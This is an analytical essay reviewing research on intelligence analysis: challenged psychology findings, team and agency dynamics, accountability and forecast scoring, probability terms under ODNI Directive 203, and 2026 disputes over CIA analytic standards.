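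The researchers supplied the hypotheses in these experiments, so they didn't test the technique's first step, which is generating hypotheses. The technique may help most there, by helping analysts think of a possibility that everyone else has missed. It also leaves a written record for colleagues to check. But tests so far have not supported the claim that it makes analysts' probabilities more accurate. Some researchers also question whether analysts' biases need correcting. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, note arguments that critics have overstated these biases and that correcting one bias may produce its opposite.

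### Findings that have been challenged

Some of the psychology research that Spellman's chapter relies on has aged badly. She cites the belief that basketball players have a "hot hand" as an example of seeing patterns that aren't there. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded that players' streaks were no more than chance would produce.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a statistical error in that work. If you flip a fair coin three times and record only the flips that come right after heads, six of the eight possible sequences give you at least one flip to record. The proportions of heads among the recorded flips in those six sequences are 0, 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, which average 5/12, less than one half. For the same reason, a player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50 percent chance of scoring should appear to do about 8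 percentage points worse after three hits in a row than after three misses in a row.

The 26 players in the 1985 experiment shot about 3 percentage points better after hits. The original researchers read this as no effect, but correcting for the bias raises the difference to 13 points. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) found that the evidence against chance came from just one player, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18, and that settling the question would take far more data. On either analysis, the experiment can't support Spellman's unqualified statement that the streaks were chance.

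She also reports that people are more likely to solve the following problem if it appears in a hard-to-read font. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 experiments with more than 7,000 participants, who solved an average of 1.43 out of three such problems in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. Even in the original experiment, the whole effect came from a different problem, not the bat and ball.

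The third doubtful finding is that people say they are happier with life in good weather, unless the interviewer asks about the weather first. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that the 1983 study reported a difference of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is more than the gap of about 1.5 between recently married and recently widowed people. A later study of a million Americans found no effect. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found an effect in two Canadian surveys, so the weather may matter, but probably much less than the 1983 study implied.

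Spellman's explanation of why people err doesn't depend on any of these studies. People still expect tails after three heads, whether or not the hot hand in basketball is real. Experts on randomness also took three decades to notice the error in the 1985 analysis, which supports her point that people misjudge randomness. The problems with the studies do weaken her more hopeful suggestions. She used the weather study to argue that people can set aside an irrelevant influence once they notice it, and the font study to argue that a feeling of difficulty makes them check their work. An experiment with anagrams still supports the first idea, but neither is a safe basis for training analysts.

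### Working in teams

Analysts rarely work alone, and Reid Hastie, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, considers how teams can help. He distinguishes three kinds of team task: making an estimate, such as when Iran could launch a nuclear missile; detecting a change, such as a shift in opium production; and solving a complex problem, such as working out what would follow if Pakistan's government fell. His most detailed advice is about estimates.

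Hastie says that a team doing any of these tasks needs a recognized identity, enough resources, a clear and challenging goal, members with suitable skills and roles, and the habit of monitoring and correcting its own work. He thinks most teams are too large and too uniform, and suggests about five members who differ in knowledge and outlook. Social diversity is no substitute for these differences and can make communication harder.

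Hastie divides estimation into five subtasks: defining the problem, gathering information, deciding when to stop, combining the information and writing the response. The team should first agree on the question, but members should then search independently, because people who talk too early start to think alike. If someone says that a shipment of aluminum tubes is for enriching uranium, colleagues tend to recall facts about nuclear weapons and forget about ordinary rockets. After the search, the team should debate vigorously, converge on an answer and record any remaining dissent.

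Team members may fail to share what they know even when they are willing to. Suppose that four facts suggest a weapons program and three suggest a civilian one. Each of four analysts knows all three civilian facts and a different one of the weapons facts. Each analyst starts out favoring the civilian explanation, though together they have more evidence for a weapons program. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often miss the better-supported explanation because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. They do better when members disagree at the start, or when each member has a known specialty and the others expect to hear about it.

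The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think" for the mistaken judgments on Iraq, using Irving Janis's term for excessive conformity in small, close-knit groups. Jervis objected that the judgments came from individuals and large, shifting groups. Hastie concedes that experiments haven't supported the details of Janis's theory, but he still considers conformity to a leader or customer a serious danger.

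In laboratory studies, teams usually perform between the level of their average member and that of their best. Hastie answers skeptics of teams by saying that many intelligence problems are too big for one person. That is true, but the people working on them don't necessarily need to meet, since an agency can also combine their separate judgments, as Mandel and colleagues did.

The Good Judgment Project later provided a better test, because it randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams. The teams were more accurate, and elite teams of the best forecasters did better still. Members shared information and argued about their reasons, but each entered their own forecast, which fits Hastie's advice to protect independence. The elite teams fit his advice on size less well, since they had about a dozen members. Working online may have spared them some of the usual problems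 of a large group, such as waiting for a turn to speak. The project's questions were short-range forecasts with clear answers, so its results support what Hastie says about estimates more than what he says about complex problems.

### Rivalry between agencies

The volunteers also had no agencies to defend. Catherine Tinsley, who studies organizations at Georgetown University, explains that this matters because people tend to favor their own group and see outsiders as all alike. Experimenters have produced this favoritism even in groups based only on a shared birthday. Agencies do have good reasons to specialize. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the State Department's analysts studied the diplomatic consequences while the Defense Intelligence Agency watched for military movements.

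Tinsley argues that better incentives alone won't end rivalry between agencies, because people favor their own group even when they would gain by cooperating with another. Frequent contact isn't enough either, since men and women deal with each other constantly and still see the other sex as more uniform than their own. Rivalry gets worse when people feel threatened, have to work fast or are strongly attached to their group's culture. Leaders could therefore reduce it by protecting each agency's standing and bringing analysts together before a crisis. Expectations also affect collaboration. In an experiment by Kathleen O'Connor and Tinsley, people who held a favorable stereotype of their partner collaborated well and produced more, even when the stereotype was false and only one of the two held it.

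Most of this evidence comes from outside the intelligence agencies, so the size of the effect inside them is unknown. Tinsley also says that analysts' stereotypes of other agencies, such as the belief that Defense Intelligence Agency analysts exaggerate military threats, may be true or false and that this is "irrelevant". She is right that it doesn't matter for explaining why analysts avoid one another, but it matters a great deal for judging a report, because a reader should discount warnings from an office that regularly exaggerates. Scoring each agency's past forecasts would show whether the distrust is deserved.

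## Accountability and the communication of uncertainty

Agencies that score analysts' judgments have to decide whether to hold analysts accountable for the scores. In their chapter of the National Research Council volume, Tetlock and Mellers warn that accountability can harm judgment as well as improve it. In some experiments, people who expected to justify their answers were better calibrated and more attentive to evidence against their views. In other experiments, accountability made people stick with failing decisions, avoid risk and give more weight to irrelevant details.

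### Judging the method or the result

Managers can judge analysts on how they reached a conclusion (process accountability) or on whether it proved right (outcome accountability). The original 2007 version of Directive 203 leaned heavily toward process. Seven of its eight standards concerned practices such as describing sources, separating evidence from assumptions and arguing logically. The eighth called for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. Tetlock and Mellers object that the agencies assume good procedure leads to accuracy and have not tested the assumption, though they don't object to the procedure itself.

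Analysts' results depend partly on luck, which is a good reason to judge their process instead. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right, so in an office of 100 guessers, about 19 would look talented. An agency that rewarded a few big successes would promote some of these guessers and punish careful analysts who were surprised by events. Fear of punishment can also push people toward the consensus. Mutual fund managers herd together for this reason, believing that they can't all be fired.

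People can also game outcome measures. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz once received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, both at a cost to the company. Analysts could pad their records with easy questions or argue that a failed forecast was "almost right". Comparing analysts only on questions they had all answered would prevent padding, but it might encourage them to hide information from one another. Tetlock and Mellers suggest scoring teams to reduce that temptation.

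Process standards can also be abused. Reviews can become rituals in which colleagues approve each other's work, and analysts may put effort into looking rigorous instead of working on the problem. A dogmatic manager can call a dissenter's methods deficient. A record of outcomes gives the dissenter some protection, because it can eventually show who was right.

Tetlock and Mellers use a simple economic model to explain why analysts might still prefer to be accountable for process. An analyst's output is y = a + e, where a is effort and e is luck. Her pay is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus for each unit of output. Under pure process accountability, b is zero. A higher b rewards effort but also exposes her to luck. If b is 0.5, bad luck that lowers output by 10 units costs her 5 units of pay, however hard she worked. A fixed salary and process accountability therefore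 become more attractive to analysts as their field becomes less predictable. The model doesn't show what the government should prefer, and it assumes a fair measure of y, which the agencies lack.

The chapter recommends experimenting with mixtures of process and outcome accountability. Some financial firms reward staff for being right but limit the risks they can take, and may fire someone who makes "too much money" by exceeding those limits. An intelligence agency could similarly require analysts to document their sources and consider alternatives, then score the resulting forecasts.

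Critics have several practical objections to scoring, including that it can penalize an analyst who foresees an event but gets its date wrong. In 1988 a Soviet specialist might have expected the Soviet Union to collapse within ten years but not within five. She would have been wrong about the date but much closer than most experts. Asking for a probability at each date solves this problem, since she would lose points on the five-year forecast and gain them on the ten-year one. Forecasts that depend on a policy are harder to score. If an analyst predicts the effects of sanctions that the government never imposes, nobody can find out whether she was right.

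Analysts may also exaggerate a danger on purpose and then defend this by saying that underestimating it would have been a worse mistake. The best solution is for analysts to give their honest probability and for officials to decide how high it must be before they act.

Nobody knows how close analysts already are to the best accuracy their subjects allow. If they are close, more accountability will mostly shift their threshold for warning. Tetlock and Mellers therefore proposed cheap, repeated competitions between analytic methods. The questions would vary in five respects:

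- how rare the events are;
- how stable the environment is;
- how unequal the costs of misses and false alarms are;
- how far ahead the forecasts look;
- whether they concern one leader's decision or something larger, such as the survival of an alliance.

According to the chapter, no method was likely to perform best in every case. Later forecasting tournaments compared methods, but they relied on short-range questions. Their results are therefore a weak guide to how well any method predicts sudden upheavals, which the chapter says both experts and statistical models predict badly.

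Scoring may also offend the analysts it is meant to help, because observers tend to demand outcome measures from organizations they distrust. Critics of corporations, for example, want numerical targets for hiring minorities, and critics of public schools want test results. Analysts could reasonably suspect that scoring reflects similar distrust, so Tetlock and Mellers advise agencies to present it as a way to find out what works.

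### What a client needs to know

An accurate forecast can still fail to help a client who misunderstands it or needed to know something else. In his chapter on communication, Fischhoff recommends starting with the client's decision and ranking facts by how much knowing them would improve that decision.

Suppose an official values successful sanctions at +10, failed sanctions at −6 and doing nothing at 0. Success depends entirely on whether allies cooperate, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will. Imposing sanctions is then worth 2 on average (half of 10 minus half of 6). If an analyst could find out beforehand what the allies would do, the official would impose sanctions only when they would work, for an average value of 5. The information is therefore worth 3. A report that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing for this purpose.

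Clients who face no immediate decision need to understand what drives a situation, so they can recognize when a decision is coming. Fischhoff suggests drawing a diagram of the relevant factors and testing which of them affect the outcome most. For example, if a government would fall once its people thought it couldn't handle an emergency, analysts should study its disease surveillance and disaster response.

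Analysts can't reliably guess what clients want by watching them. Fischhoff favors close contact, or an interview that moves from open questions to specific ones. The analyst might ask what matters most in South Asia, follow up on whatever the client mentions, and finally ask about an important local leader who hasn't come up. Standard request forms take less time, but analyst and client may never discover that they are using the same word differently.

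Fischhoff also wants analysts to test whether readers understand their messages. Test readers can think aloud as they read a draft, which may reveal interpretations the writer never imagined. After the client has read the final version, analysts can ask what he remembers, how he understood a key phrase and what he would infer about a related case. Officials may not have time for this. Their staff can tell analysts what the officials need, but may misread their views or have agendas of their own.

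Fischhoff acknowledges that most of the underlying research used people without expert knowledge, and that laboratory conditions often exaggerate effects. These limits are good reasons to test real intelligence reports on their readers, which would cost little compared with collecting the intelligence.

### Words or numbers

Analysts have argued for decades about how to express probability. In 1964, Sherman Kent, who oversaw National Intelligence Estimates at the CIA, thought vague expressions were too habitual to ban, but he wanted analysts to use them sparingly. For key judgments, he wanted them to think in odds and then pick a word from a chart with five rough categories. Heuer went further in 1999 and urged analysts to state numerical probabilities or odds routinely.

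The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976. More than thirty years later, National Intelligence Estimates still included a standard page explaining that they used words because numbers might imply too much precision. The page arranged the words on a scale without numbers. According to the page, the estimates would also assign high, moderate or low confidence levels, but McClelland did not find the word "confidence" in the recent estimates he searched.

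An official might mistake "65 percent" for the result of a calculation, so an analyst worried about false precision can give a range instead. A reader who sees only "likely" has to guess how likely. Fischhoff reports that people can usually translate their beliefs into probabilities that fit their other beliefs. When the numbers are wrong, the usual cause is bad information. The Canadian analysts' record also shows that numerical forecasts made inside an agency can be highly informative.

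Habit may be the bigger obstacle to expressing uncertainty in numbers. People prefer to receive numbers, but when they write they prefer to use words, which are easier to produce. An agency that lets its writers choose will therefore tend to get words.

Fischhoff's main illustration is a survey from October 2005, when avian flu was widely reported but with few numerical estimates. Researchers asked two groups for the probability that the virus would start to spread efficiently between humans within three years. The median answer was 15 percent among 19 public health experts and 60 percent among 18 experts in other fields, mostly technology. Fischhoff writes that the gap apparently resulted from imprecise communication. He may be right, but the groups also differed in medical knowledge, so the survey can't confirm it. A fair test would randomly give some readers a number and others only words.

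A numerical probability doesn't help if readers don't know what event it refers to. In the late 1970s the National Weather Service met resistance to its rain forecasts, and studies found that people were confused about the event being forecast. Some people thought a 70 percent chance of rain meant rain over 70 percent of the area, or for 70 percent of the time, when it meant a 70 percent chance of measurable rain. People can also overlook how small risks add up. Only one car ride in 5 million ends in a fatal crash, but over a lifetime of driving the risk is about 1 in 200. Fischhoff advises doing this arithmetic for the reader.

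The Iraq failure led to the rules on confidence. According to the intelligence community's own National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of whether analysts properly expressed uncertainty, and under the 2007 directive analysts had to state their confidence and the reasons for it.

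The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) revised Directive 203 in January 2015. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a numerical range:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
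| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could confuse the chance of an event with the quality of the evidence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. Confidence and likelihood can differ widely, as when someone is highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

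The table improves on a scale without numbers, but some of its ranges are wide. Suppose the analyst means 80 percent by "likely" and the reader assumes 55 percent. If 80 percent is correct, the misreading adds the square of the difference, about 0.06, to the expected Brier score of the reader's belief. That is nearly as large as the Canadian analysts' average score of 0.074.

The problem grows when analysts build on one another's work, so, as Fischhoff points out, they need precise probabilities from their colleagues. If an attack requires two steps, and the first is "likely" and the second is "likely" once the first has happened, the attack's probability could be anywhere from 30 to 64 percent. Under the directive's definitions, the attack could be unlikely, roughly even or likely.

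The committee wanted a numerical probability in every forecast. The revised directive requires only the words, so officials who have never seen the table defining them may not know what ranges they stand for. Printing the range next to the word would help these officials and take almost no effort. Some people in the field also want to change the scale itself. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for a way of expressing probability that is useful to customers and practical for analysts.

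### Why agencies resist change

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, explains in the last chapter of the National Research Council volume why even sensible reforms of government agencies often fail. Businesses also struggle to change, although they may close if they don't. Nearly a third of the American businesses operating in 1990 had failed within four years. Government agencies seldom face that threat, and political opponents often have a say in their design. Agency managers also have less freedom than business managers to hire, fire and move money.

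Intelligence agencies' leaders also leave sooner than corporate chief executives. Chief executives average about seven years in the job, but between the 2001 attacks and the writing of the chapter, CIA directors averaged two years and Directors of National Intelligence about a year and a half. A director who started a scoring program might leave before it had produced enough results to judge.

Zegart also argues that people adopt a new practice only if it benefits them personally. This is a serious obstacle to scorekeeping, because the government gains from better forecasts while analysts must learn the method and managers risk an embarrassing score. Good leadership can help, but she thinks changes last only when careers depend on them.

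The way an agency divides its work can matter even if everyone in it reasons well. Zegart borrows an example from Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, in which nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region. A 1 means that the analyst sees growing activity:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Qaeda-affiliated groups | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Iran-affiliated groups | 1 | 0 | 1 |
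| Unaffiliated groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bureau chief reports concern if at least two of his three analysts are concerned, and the agency's director warns the president if at least two of the three bureaus report concern. If each bureau covers a region, only the bureau for Region A reports concern, so the director sends no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, both the al Qaeda and Iran bureaus report concern, so the director sends one. The analysts' judgments are the same in both cases, so the warning depends on how the agency groups its analysts. Scoring each analyst would not reveal this problem, so an agency also needs to score the warnings that reach its customers.

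Something similar happened at the FBI in the summer of 2001. An agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools, agents in Minneapolis detained a suspicious flight student, and the New York office was looking for two men who later took part in the September 11 hijackings. The Bureau had 56 largely independent field offices, and the agents on each case didn't know about the other two, so nobody could compare the clues. That problem isn't a product of hindsight, though hindsight does make these clues stand out from all the others that came to nothing.

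Standard procedures can also suppress a good warning. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at a contractor tried to stop the launch because they feared that cold weather would damage the rocket seals. Their evidence was partly qualitative, and NASA's managers, who were used to quantitative analysis, disregarded it. An agency that required numerical probabilities could make the same mistake, so it should ask analysts to quantify their concerns without dismissing those that they can only estimate roughly.

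Zegart admits that organization theory is mostly about firms and neglects politics. Her account explains why reforms fail better than it predicts which will succeed, but it fits the history of Directive 203 fairly well. The agencies accepted shared rules for writing reports, which threatened few careers, but most intelligence organizations still did not score their forecasts a decade after the volume appeared.

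### What the agencies adopted

The 2015 revision also strengthened the standard on accuracy. Analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should write clearly enough for someone to check later whether their judgments were accurate. ODNI did not require anyone to do this check, although each agency must review its reports against nine analytic standards, one of which is accuracy. Later amendments required annual training and made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, more independent. In 2019, the National Academies returned to the subject with a decadal survey that set out a ten-year research agenda.

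The standards were still in use in February 2026, when they became part of a political dispute. CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised because they did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the previous decade, and an internal review led by the agency's deputy director agreed with the board. Sen. Mark Warner objected that political appointees had driven the decision and said that intelligence professionals should make such judgments (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

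Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that analysts who depend too much on elected officials may tell the officials what they want to hear, while analysts as secure as tenured professors may ignore officials' legitimate needs and write only for one another. They compare analysts with the staff of the Federal Reserve, whose independence from politicians seems to help the Fed manage the economy, but they do not say how much independence analysts should have.

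The dispute shows a weakness of relying on process alone. Standards such as logical argument and proper treatment of alternatives leave a lot to the reviewer's discretion, so the choice of reviewer matters greatly. Nineteen flawed reports among hundreds would not show widespread bias, and a report can break a procedural rule and still reach correct conclusions. Scored forecasts would give both sides evidence that is harder to reinterpret, although they couldn't settle disputes over reports that made no forecasts.

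There are also signs of pressure from above. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman. According to the article, the number of employees worried that political influence is undermining objective analysis has risen significantly since Donald Trump returned to office. The CIA has not published the results, the survey is voluntary and the number of respondents is unclear, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the worry is. The reported rise is still a warning sign, and the agency should investigate it.

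As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard also began cutting the budget and staff of the office responsible for the standards, according to The Cipher Brief. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' broader charge that the president is dismantling much of what the government built after the September 11 attacks. The Director's office reviews analysis across the intelligence community and houses the ombuds. Deep cuts could therefore weaken the process accountability that the agencies adopted before they have built a system for judging outcomes.
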